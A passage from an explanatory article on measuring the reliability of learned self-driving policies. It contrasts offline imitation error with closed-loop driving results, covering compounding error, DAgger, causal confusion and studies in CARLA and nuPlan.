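# Reliability metrics for learned driving policies: offline error and closed-loop safety

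## What is a learned driving policy, and what does it mean to call one reliable?

A driving policy is the function that maps what a vehicle senses to a control command or a planned path. In a learned policy, that function is a neural network that learns mostly by imitating recorded driving. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this approach back to ALVINN, a network that predates modern deep learning and turned road images into steering commands. They give PilotNet, which steered a real car from camera images in 2016, as the modern starting point.

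Conventional self-driving software has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers can test each one against its own standard. That doesn't work well when the policy is a single network that maps camera images to a path. Evaluators have to judge its driving as a whole, either by comparing its outputs with recorded driving or by letting it drive and counting failures. The comparison is far easier, but counting failures more directly measures what matters to passengers and pedestrians.

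### Learning from recordings

The basic training method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on pairs of situation and expert action. An expert drives while a computer stores, several times a second, what the sensors pick up and what the expert does. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make its outputs as close as possible, on average, to the expert's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective like this:

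minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

Here oᵢ is a recorded observation, yᵢ is the expert's action or path in that situation, π_θ(oᵢ) is the policy's output, and the loss L measures the difference between π_θ(oᵢ) and yᵢ. The average of this difference is the policy's imitation error.

An image alone doesn't determine where the car should go, since a car approaching a crossroads could turn left, turn right or drive straight on from the same view. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) therefore paired each image with a command such as "turn left at the next intersection".

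*Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Antonelo, Couto and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on a small data set, recorded from an automated expert driving ten routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The recordings contain 21,287 pairs of observation and action, sampled ten times a second over about 36 minutes and 8 km of driving, and the researchers used eight of the routes for training. The most common action was going straight at a steady pace. The rarest was pulling away after a traffic light turned green, and an average over all samples gives it almost no weight. When the researchers weighted each sample by the inverse of how common its action was, the policy learned to finish all ten routes without an infraction, which plain cloning on the same data did not achieve. The task was simplified, with a top-down map as input instead of camera images,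 but ordinary driving dominates the average in large data sets too.

Cloning is now often only the first stage of training. Yang and colleagues survey the refinements that follow, such as rewards for safe driving or corrections from a stronger teacher.

### Controls or a path

Antonelo and colleagues' policy outputs two controls, one number for steering and one for acceleration, with negative acceleration meaning braking. Most recent research policies instead output a path, a series of points for the car to reach at set times over the next few seconds. A separate controller turns the path into steering and pedal commands. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. nuPlan's controller first uses a tracker to pick the controls that best follow the planned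 path, then uses a simple model of the car's motion to compute where those controls would take the car.

Direct control needs fewer parts, but Guan and colleagues point out that it is hard to constrain or interpret. If the policy outputs a path instead, software can check that path against road edges and other vehicles before the car moves, but a driving test then measures the controller as well as the policy. In *LaWanle*, a study of turns at junctions, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) swapped one controller for another in a simulator, and their policy then passed half as many turns.

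### One left turn, scored two ways

Take a left turn that a human driver once made with the cameras running.

In offline evaluation, also called open-loop evaluation, the evaluator feeds the policy the images recorded just before the junction. The policy outputs a path, and the evaluator measures how far it lies from the one the human drove. The next recorded frame shows the view from where the human was a moment later, regardless of the policy's path. If the policy planned to take the turn a little wide, the error doesn't affect its later inputs, because they still show the road from the human's position and heading.

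In closed-loop evaluation the policy starts from the same spot, but the controller carries out the beginning of its plan. The car is now slightly wide and a degree or two off in heading. The simulator produces the view from there, and the policy plans again from it. The new plan may correct the error or add to it, so the car may end the turn in the correct road or on the pavement.

Gao and colleagues collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving logs. In one pair of drives, a policy reached the same junction twice with nearly the same position, heading and speed. It corrected a small heading error inside the junction on one drive, but on the other the error grew and the car left the road. An offline test contains only situations that the human driver reached, so it cannot include the drive where the car left the road.

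The gap is not subtle. On the recorded turns of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a logged frame, the plans of four leading models succeeded 86–95% of the time under a strict rule. Driving for themselves, under a more lenient rule, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator. The turns and the pass rules differ between those two tests, so a closer comparison helps. For one of the models, Gao and colleagues checked whether the point two seconds ahead on its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions this happened on 2–3% of frames when the model planned from the human's positions, and on 12% when it planned from its own. (The usual name for mistakes that feed on themselves in this way is compounding error.)

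### The other road users

A closed-loop simulation also needs traffic. The simplest source is log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the tested vehicle does. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) explains that in nuPlan's 15-second scenarios, the open-loop test replays everything, including the tested vehicle. In the closed-loop test, the policy drives that vehicle, and the other road users either repeat their recorded movements or respond to it.

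Replay works as long as the policy does roughly what the human did. Suppose the human turned left at once and the car behind followed. If the policy waits two seconds for a bigger gap, the replayed car hits it from behind. This artefact is common. *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of the benchmark, reports that most interventions in an earlier set of closed-loop simulations came from traffic that could not react.

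Reactive agents are simulated road users that respond to the tested vehicle. In nuPlan, simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. Each car starts from its logged position and speed, then keeps to the centre of its lane. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model. A simulated car will therefore brake if the tested vehicle slows down in front of it, but a pedestrian will keep walking at the recorded pace even if the tested vehicle is about to hit them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula-driven cars with learned agents that behave more like people, so the result also depends on how realistic a second neural network is.

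### Distance from the expert

For a policy that outputs controls, the standard offline measure is mean squared error (MSE). With aᵢ for the expert's action in sample i and âᵢ for the policy's:

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖âᵢ − aᵢ‖²

For a policy that outputs a path, evaluators use displacement error. Let pₜ be the recorded position at step t, p̂ₜ the planned one, and T the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are:

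ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Planning benchmarks often report the same distances as L2. Here are two plans for the left turn, with positions in metres ahead of the car and to its left.

| Time | Recorded | Plan A | Error of A | Plan B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 m | (6, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (11, 2) | (12, 2) | 1 m | (10, 2) | 1 m |
| 3 s | (14, 6) | (18, 3) | 5 m | (11, 2) | 5 m |

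Both plans have an ADE of (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 m and an FDE of 5 m. Their mean squared error is also the same, at 26/3, or about 8.7 square metres, and nearly all of it comes from the last point because squaring gives large errors more weight. But the plans describe different driving. Plan A keeps its speed and runs wide across the junction, while Plan B brakes and stays almost on the line the human drove. Plan A crashes if there is a lorry in the outer lane, and Plan B might crash if the lorry is close behind instead.

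### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a specified failure does not happen over a stated amount of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, defines it as R = 1 − F, the chance of driving a mile without a failure. F is the failure rate per mile, estimated by dividing the number of failures by the number of miles driven. For human drivers in the United States in 2013, the report gives rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

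If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of finishing an m-mile trip without a failure is R^m, where R is the chance of finishing one mile without a failure. At the human rate for reported crashes, about one in 53,000 ten-mile trips would end in a crash. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) also assume constant risk in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, but warn that this assumption may not hold because developers update the software during testing, and roads and weather change.

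A reliability figure means little unless we know which failures it counts. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes two crash rates for American drivers: 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per mile from a study of everyday driving, and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile from police reports. The first is about fourteen times the second, although both are called crash probability.

A failure rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive are called its operational design domain. nuPlan's recordings leave out heavy rain and night, so a score on them can't support a claim about driving in either. Turn pass rates, which measure reliability per turn rather than per mile, also vary greatly with conditions. One model in Gao and colleagues' study passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another.

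Li and colleagues report an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.4 m for a planning model that they use in evaluating the safety of production cars. This average distance can't be converted into crashes per mile without knowing when the errors occur, in which direction they point, what objects are there, and what the car does next.

Averaging also hides the rare failures that a failure rate counts. A policy that is 10 cm off the expert in 9,999 situations and 10 m off in one has an average error of about 10.1 cm. A policy that is 20 cm off everywhere has about twice the average error but may never hit anything.

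### Why developers still score offline

Researchers still use offline scores because closed-loop testing is expensive, noisy or dangerous. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a closed-loop benchmark, notes that offline evaluation is cheap and needs no simulator, whereas safety largely confines closed-loop evaluation to simulation. Testing an unproven policy in traffic puts other people at risk, and Codevilla and colleagues add that a fleet of test cars is out of reach for most researchers. Recordings are plentiful, since an hour of driving with three cameras at ten frames a second gives 108,000 images. Researchers can also test every new version of a policy on the same images.

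The repeatability of offline scores is valuable because a single closed-loop run can mislead. In one simulator, Gao and colleagues drove each turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23–41% of the turns had both passes and failures, depending on the start. An offline score on fixed data doesn't vary this way, so a developer can at least tell whether a change affected it. Yang and colleagues accept offline scores as auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality.

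The proposed metrics fall into six families. Expert-matching errors, such as MSE, ADE and FDE, measure how far a policy's output lies from what an expert did. Rule-based scores on recorded drives, such as NAVSIM's PDM Score, check a short planned path for problems like collisions and leaving the road. Closed-loop simulator scores, such as CARLA's Driving Score, combine the share of a route completed with penalties for infractions. Surrogate safety measures, such as time to collision, use close calls to indicate crash risk. Mileage statistics use the distance driven and the failures observed to put limits on the true failure rate. Rare-event simulation creates dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then reweights the results to reflect how often those conditions really occur. Before deployment, a developer may combine such figures in a safety case, which is a structured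 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

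## Why can a policy with a small imitation error drive badly?

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, and its policy points it half a degree to the left of where the expert would. If the error persists for six seconds, the car drifts 15 × 6 × sin 0.5° ≈ 0.79 m to the left. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so after this drift it has almost reached the line.

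If the error stays at half a degree but its sign is random at each 0.1 s step, each step moves the car 1.3 cm to one side or the other, and most of these movements cancel over 60 steps. The typical offset (root mean square) is 1.3 cm × √60, or about 0.10 m.

Both cases have a mean absolute error of half a degree and the same mean squared error, yet the first car has drifted nearly eight times as far. The effect of a constant error, or bias, grows in proportion to time, while that of random noise grows only with the square root of time. A bias in the turning rate is worse than either. If the car turns half a degree per second too much, it is about 2.4 m to the side after six seconds.

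Neither of these cars reacts to being off course. A real policy gets a new image at every step and may steer back if it has learned how. But recordings of good driving contain few examples of a car recovering from a bad position. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters through its own driving is called distribution shift, and most of the theory is about how much worse it can make the driving.

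### The quadratic bound

The classic analysis is Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). At each step, the policy either matches the expert or makes a mistake, and the step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (worst). Let εₜ be the chance of a mistake at step t in situations the expert reaches. An offline test measures ε, the average of εₜ over a drive of T steps.

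Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert would reach and the offline error rate still applies. After the first mistake, all bets are off. The car may be somewhere the training data never covered, and the policy may get everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step t can therefore cost up to T − t + 1, which gives:

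extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

A policy that makes ten decisions a second for one minute makes T = 600 decisions. With a mistake rate of ε = 0.001, we would expect 0.6 mistakes if mistakes never led to further ones. Under the bound, the total can reach the equivalent of 360 completely bad steps out of 600. It reaches 360 only if all the risk falls on the first step, which then has a 60% chance of ruining the whole drive. If the risk is the same at every step, the total is about 180.

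*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an exact formula for a simple sequence-prediction problem in which the predictor sees its own previous output. With the same T and ε, the formula gives about 126 expected mistakes, about 200 times the number implied by the offline error rate, so the earlier numbers aren't just the result of loose estimates.

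### DAgger

The same paper introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which gets the expert to label the situations that the learner actually reaches. It works like this:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy drive, and store the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

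The guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε′, where ε′ is the mistake rate in the policy's own situations. If the expert can always undo a mistake within two seconds, u is at most 20, and a mistake rate of 0.001 adds at most 12 bad steps a minute. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger also has to achieve a low ε′, which may be harder than achieving a low ε because the policy's own situations are messier.

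Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With plain cloning, more laps from the human expert didn't help, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

Doing this is harder on a public road, because someone has to let a partly trained policy drive into danger. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner reaches partway through training.

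### A loss function that removes the horizon

Is quadratic growth the price of learning from recordings alone? Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. In their setting, the policy gives a probability to every possible action, and training minimises the logarithmic loss:

Σ log(1/π(aₜ | xₜ))

Here xₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the expert's action, and the sum is over all steps of all recorded drives. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this training picks the policy that makes the recorded drives as a whole most probable.

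Their proof turns on the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a drive. Call it q. Two drives are identical until the first departure, so for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, q is the same whether we follow the expert's drives or the policy's. Distribution shift therefore adds nothing. If the total cost of a drive can't exceed R, the extra cost is at most Rq. For n recorded drives and N candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

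extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

The number of steps T no longer appears in the bound. If we only count whether a drive ends in a crash, then R = 1 and the bound is the same for long and short drives. If every step has its own penalty, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T.

This is consistent with the older result. A mistake rate of 0.001 per step is compatible with q = 0.6 over 600 steps, and with R = 600 the cost is again 360. The gain comes from training that controls q directly, whereas counting mistakes step by step controls only ε.

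However, this result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly, and the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as practically all driving networks do. If no candidate matches the expert and the best one errs at a rate ε₀ per step, training that counts mistakes can again leave the learner short of the expert by an amount proportional to RTε₀. In the experiments, the expert was a neural network, and the researchers guaranteed a match by giving the learner the same architecture. The learner's shortfall then didn't grow with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, and grew only mildly in a simple car-racing task.

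### Why continuous actions are harder

A steering angle is a real number, so a learned policy will almost never output exactly the expert's angle. If every difference counts as a mistake, even a thousandth of a degree, then the policy makes a mistake at every step, so q = 1 and the bound Rq is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that closed-loop error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even when the expert's actions can be learned to high accuracy on the expert's own states. In their family of control problems, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out on their own, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. For any method that learns only from the recordings and returns a smooth, simple policy, some problem in the family makes the closed-loop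 error at least proportional to 1.05^T times the achievable offline error, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. A simple policy here looks only at the current state, and any randomness in it is the same in every state. The factor 1.05^T exceeds 1,000 at 142 steps.

A one-dimensional version shows the mechanism. Let x be the car's deviation from the expert's path and u the correction, and suppose that

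xₜ₊₁ = sρxₜ + uₜ

where ρ is slightly above 1 and s is either +1 or −1. The expert never deviates, so the recordings don't reveal s. A smooth policy behaves like u = kx near the path, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on s. Whatever k is, one of these has a size of at least ρ, so in one of the two possible worlds the deviation grows exponentially.

This toy system is unstable to begin with, so the result is less surprising. The real construction has two systems that are both stable without control input. But any smooth policy that copies the expert in the directions the recordings cover makes one of the two systems unstable in a direction the recordings don't cover.

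Simchowitz and colleagues also used ordinary behaviour cloning to train a policy on their construction. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its closed-loop error rose. A developer watching only the offline score would have thought the policy was improving.

The two results differ mainly in how closely they assume a policy can match the expert. Foster and colleagues' result requires a policy that can reproduce the expert's actions exactly, which is realistic when actions come from a finite list, like moves in a board game. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the policy can only approximate those actions. Rounding steering angles to a finite list doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

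### Ways out of exponential growth

The exponential result covers only simple policies, and robotics researchers already use several that aren't.

One remedy is action chunking, where the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the machine carries out several of them before the policy receives a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if the system is stable when left alone, chunks above a fairly short minimum length keep the closed-loop error within a constant multiple of the offline error, however long the task. Within each chunk, the system's own stability damps the deviation, and the policy has fewer chances to make it worse. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that predicts several seconds ahead but replans at every step, because the machine doesn't carry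 out the chunk.

Another is the diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Its randomness can depend on the situation, which helps. In the one-dimensional example, a policy could toss a coin to choose between u = ρx and u = −ρx. Whatever s is, the deviation has a half chance of vanishing at once and otherwise slightly more than doubles. With ρ = 1.05, the chance that the deviation survives five steps is 1 in 32, but by then it is about 41 times as large. This helps on a typical drive but is a concern when rare crashes matter. In the researchers' simulations, diffusion policies performed better than ordinary cloning, and chunking improved them further.

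The third way is to change the data. If the expert's states are spread out enough around the usual path, plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth in error, even in systems that would be unstable without the expert. Zhang and colleagues create this spread by adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands in some of the recorded runs, while storing the undisturbed command as the correct answer. The recordings then show how the expert recovers. This takes one round of data collection, whereas DAgger needs many. Something like this is necessary for unstable systems, because no algorithm that learns only from undisturbed recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

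### What the bounds mean for a real car

None of these results predicts how a particular car will drive. A policy reaches the quadratic bound only where a single mistake is about as bad as it could be. On an empty straight road, most mistakes are easy to correct, so u is small and the growth is closer to linear. The same mistake next to oncoming traffic may cause a crash. A single value of ε can't capture this difference because it weights both mistakes equally.

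The exponential result shows that there is some system on which every simple policy fails, but it doesn't show that a car is such a system. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its commands, whereas engineers know which way a car moves when the wheel is turned. With that knowledge, a developer can in principle keep only the policies that hold the car stable. Human drivers also wander within their lane, which gives the data some of the spread that helps. The measured growth is also far smaller. In the junction tests described earlier, one model's plans strayed from the human's path four to six times as often when it drove for itself as when it planned from the human's positions.

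The ways around this problem don't fully carry over to driving either. A car with its wheel held straight doesn't return to its lane, as the half-degree example shows, so it lacks the stability that chunking requires. Zhang and colleagues note that in robotics a low-level tracking controller can provide this stability, and a car's path-following controller may provide some of it. Chunking also delays reactions to traffic, since at 15 m/s a car running a one-second chunk travels 15 m without responding to anything new.

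The optimistic bound calls for the same caution. Suppose we want to guarantee at most one extra crash per million drives with 95% confidence, and there are just two candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert. Putting R = 1, N = 2 and δ = 0.05 into Foster and colleagues' formula gives about 35 million recorded drives. A real network has vastly more than two candidate settings, and probably none of them exactly matches a human driver. Fewer drives might well be enough in practice, but we couldn't conclude that from this theorem.

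### Causal confusion

A policy can also drive badly because of causal confusion, which means that it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues imagine a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking very well by looking at the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the network never starts to brake. If we cover up the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake from other cues, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

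The most common false clue is the previous action. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then pulls away, and its actions are recorded ten times a second, a policy that repeats the last action is right in 299 of 300 samples. When that policy drives, however, the car never moves again after it stops. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this failure in the CARLA simulator and called it the inertia problem. Their policies received the car's speed as an input, and in the training data a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, so the policies stopped too often and had difficulty restarting. To reduce the problem, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights.

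De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of several simulated control tasks and games. The extra information ought to be harmless. In Pong it lowered the error on held-out expert data, and the policy played worse. They also reproduce another group's results from a realistic driving game, comparing policies with and without access to the car's past positions:

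| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove worse on every measure. The collision counts vary a lot (reported spread ±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so their exact ratio isn't very meaningful, but the policy without history also did better on distance and interventions.

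More recordings of the same kind don't fix this, because the false clue works just as well in them. It also works in the held-out data, so the offline score can't reveal the problem. To address it, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then find which inputs to hide by letting the variants drive or by asking an expert about situations in which the variants disagree. A cruder method is to hide the car's past motion at random during training, as was done for the driving policy ChauffeurNet, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025).

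The problem persists in current systems. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that rely on the car's own speed and motion instead of the scene around it. It proposes a separate branch of the network that plans without this information. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a policy can get competitive scores using only the car's own state and a navigation instruction, and describes such shortcuts as still an open problem.

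### Averaging two good manoeuvres

A policy can also drive badly when it has perceived the situation correctly. Suppose a large crate is in the middle of a wide road, and half of the recorded drivers pass 2 m to the left of its centre and half pass 2 m to the right. A policy that outputs a single path and trains on squared error minimises that error by choosing the average path, which goes straight into the crate. Its squared error is 4 m² for every driver. A policy that always passes on the left avoids the crate but has twice the imitation error, because its squared error is 0 for half the drivers and 16 m² for the other half, an average of 8 m².

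The same thing can happen with speed. A car doing 15 m/s is 30 m from the stop line when the light turns amber. Some drivers brake at 4 m/s² and stop after 28 m, short of the line, and equally many carry on at the same speed and clear the junction. The average of these two responses is to brake at 2 m/s². If the policy keeps that up, the car stops after 56 m, which is 26 m past the line.

A navigation command such as "turn left" removes the ambiguity at a crossroads, but it doesn't specify which side of a crate to pass. Training with absolute error instead of squared error helps a little. If the recorded drivers split evenly between the two sides, absolute error doesn't favour any position between the two paths, and if they split unevenly, it favours the more popular side. A more thorough solution is a policy that can represent several separate options and pick one, which is the usual argument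 for diffusion policies. But an offline test that compares the chosen path with a single recording still penalises such a policy when it safely passes the crate on the other side. In this example, that safe path has an error of 4 m, while the path through the crate has an error of only 2 m.

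## How well does imitation error predict closed-loop driving?

Researchers have measured this by training many policies, scoring each one on recordings, letting each one drive in a simulator, and comparing the results. They usually summarize the comparison with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 if the results lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they show no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in driving quality that the offline score accounts for. Low error should go with good driving, so a useful error metric has a negative coefficient, and the closer it is to −1, the better.

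### Steering error in CARLA

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 policies to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator, while the automated expert controlled the speed. The policies differed in the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), network depth and loss function, among other choices. Each test had 25 trips, and the success rate was the share the policy completed. The correlations come from a town and weather that were new to the policies. They cover only the half of the policies with the better offline scores, because the researchers wanted to focus on those that worked reasonably well.

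With ordinary recordings from one forward-facing camera, the absolute correlation between mean squared error (MSE) in steering and success rate was only 0.39, so steering MSE accounted for about 15% of the variation in success rate.

The correlation was much higher with better test recordings. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings came from drives with noise added to the expert's steering, and reached 0.77 with two extra cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. At 0.77, offline error accounts for about 59% of the variation in closed-loop performance. Noise pushes the car off its usual line, and a side camera shows roughly what a car would see if it had turned too far. Both changes test the policy in situations it might get into but a good driver rarely meets.

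Changing the formula also helped, even with the ordinary recordings:

| Offline metric | What it measures | Correlation with success rate (size) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average squared steering error | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | Average steering error, ignoring sign | 0.61 |
| Speed-weighted error | Absolute error multiplied by speed | 0.57 |
| Cumulative error | Speed-weighted errors summed over 64 frames, with their signs | 0.61 |
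| Quantized error | Share of frames where policy and expert differ on "left", "straight" or "right" | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | Share of frames where the error is at least 10% of the expert's steering angle | 0.64 |

Cumulative error, which sums signed errors over 64 frames (6.4 seconds), predicted closed-loop driving no better than plain absolute error. This is surprising because the sum should expose a steady bias that carries a car off course. One possible reason is that the frames still come from the expert's drive, so the sum can't show whether the policy would steer back after drifting.

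Two of the policies had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The policy that always crashed was trained on squared error with only the forward camera, and it typically crashed because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The other was trained on absolute error with three cameras. Their steering predictions looked about equally good when plotted over time, apart from one large error by the first policy during a turn. Such a brief error has little effect on an average over hours of driving.

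Codevilla and colleagues also used the metrics as a developer would, to choose between a few versions of a policy. In 12 comparisons, the version with the lowest MSE was the best driver 6 times, and the one with the lowest thresholded error 10 times. Choosing at random would have been right nearly 5 times, so MSE was only slightly better than chance. In the training town, for example, a policy with heavy dropout (a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training) had half the MSE of a policy without it. But it completed only 19 of 25 trips, while the other completed 23. These are small samples, and some of the "best" drivers may have come first by chance.

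Any single offline metric would have had trouble predicting all the closed-loop measures, because they were only partly correlated with one another. Distance driven between infractions had a correlation of 0.77 with success rate but only 0.44 with the average share of the route covered. A metric that predicts whether the car reaches its destination may therefore be much worse at predicting how often it commits infractions.

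### Longer routes and uncertainty

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the test under harder conditions. They used 82 models and 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, and the models controlled speed as well as steering. Their main closed-loop measure was the Driving Score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions.

The two metrics that did best among the 2018 formulas did worse here. Thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with Driving Score, and quantized error only 0.22. The drop for quantized error may come partly from where the boundary between "straight" and "turning" was set. Codevilla and colleagues put it at a steering value of 0.03, whereas Aich and colleagues put it at 0.5, the midpoint of their steering range. With a boundary that high, the metric misses most ordinary steering errors.

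Aich and colleagues then proposed an uncertainty-weighted error (UWE), which gives more weight to frames where the network is unsure what to do:

UWE = Σₘ βₘ · (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ^γ Lₘ(aᵢ, âᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the expert's action in frame i, âᵢ is the policy's, and Lₘ is an ordinary error measure, such as absolute or squared error. The researchers compute the uncertainty uᵢ by running the network several times on the same frame with random parts switched off and taking the variance of its outputs. The exponent γ controls how strongly uncertainty affects the weight of an error, and βₘ is the weight of each error measure in the total. If γ = 1 and the variance is four times as high at a junction as on a straight road, the same steering error counts four times as much at the junction.

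UWE reached a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best of the older metrics. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained networks, instead of one network with parts switched off, raised UWE's correlation to 0.80.

It's unclear how much of this would carry over to new models. The paper calls the β weights "optimized" but mentions no separate set of models for choosing them. If the researchers tuned them on the same 82 models, then 0.69 partly reflects fitting, although a few weights can't fit 82 models very closely. A bigger concern is that the models aren't independent. Many are the same network saved at different stages of training, or with 10–30% of its units switched off while driving. Damaging a network at random should make it worse at both predicting and driving, which helps almost any error metric look predictive.

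A more reassuring check used the uncertainty values from a single model to score all the others. The correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which model supplied the values. UWE then works only as a list of which frames matter most. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving less weight to easy driving, although the check leaves open how the β weights were chosen.

The study also included real-world tests with small vehicles. On short indoor courses with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing the path, uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with every closed-loop measure. On a longer outdoor route with a radio-controlled car, uncertainty-weighted error was the best predictor of success rate, but plain absolute error predicted Driving Score better. Uncertainty weighting is therefore promising, but the study included no tests on a full-sized car.

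### Planners that score well one way and badly the other

Lower imitation error can even go with worse closed-loop driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* compared planners on 1,118 scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, which scores them from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path and heading match the human's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and a safe time gap to other vehicles, and a collision usually reduces it to zero for that scenario.

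| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive agents | Closed-loop, log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| The human's recorded path | – | 100 | 80 | 94 |

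The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, had the worst open-loop score but drove better than all the learned planners. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it is a small network that receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users.

For example, in one scenario in the paper, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, which lowered its offline score but raised its closed-loop score. PDM-Open correctly predicted the human's lane, but when it drove, its small errors built up until the car left the road.

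The closed-loop scores may also be misleading. The simulated cars around the tested vehicle follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which Karnchanachari and colleagues warn may give the planner that uses the same model an unfair advantage. With replayed traffic, that planner's lead over PlanCNN shrinks from five points to three. PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best with a scoring rule much like the benchmark's. In reactive traffic, the human's path gets only 80 points, 12 fewer than PDM-Closed, partly because the controller sometimes drifts off it. A policy with zero imitation error would therefore score lower than a set of simple rules, probably more because of the simulator than because of how humans drive.

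Still, the simulator probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results. PDM-Open can't respond to a pedestrian it has no information about, so its top open-loop score doesn't mean it is the safest planner.

### Driving without looking

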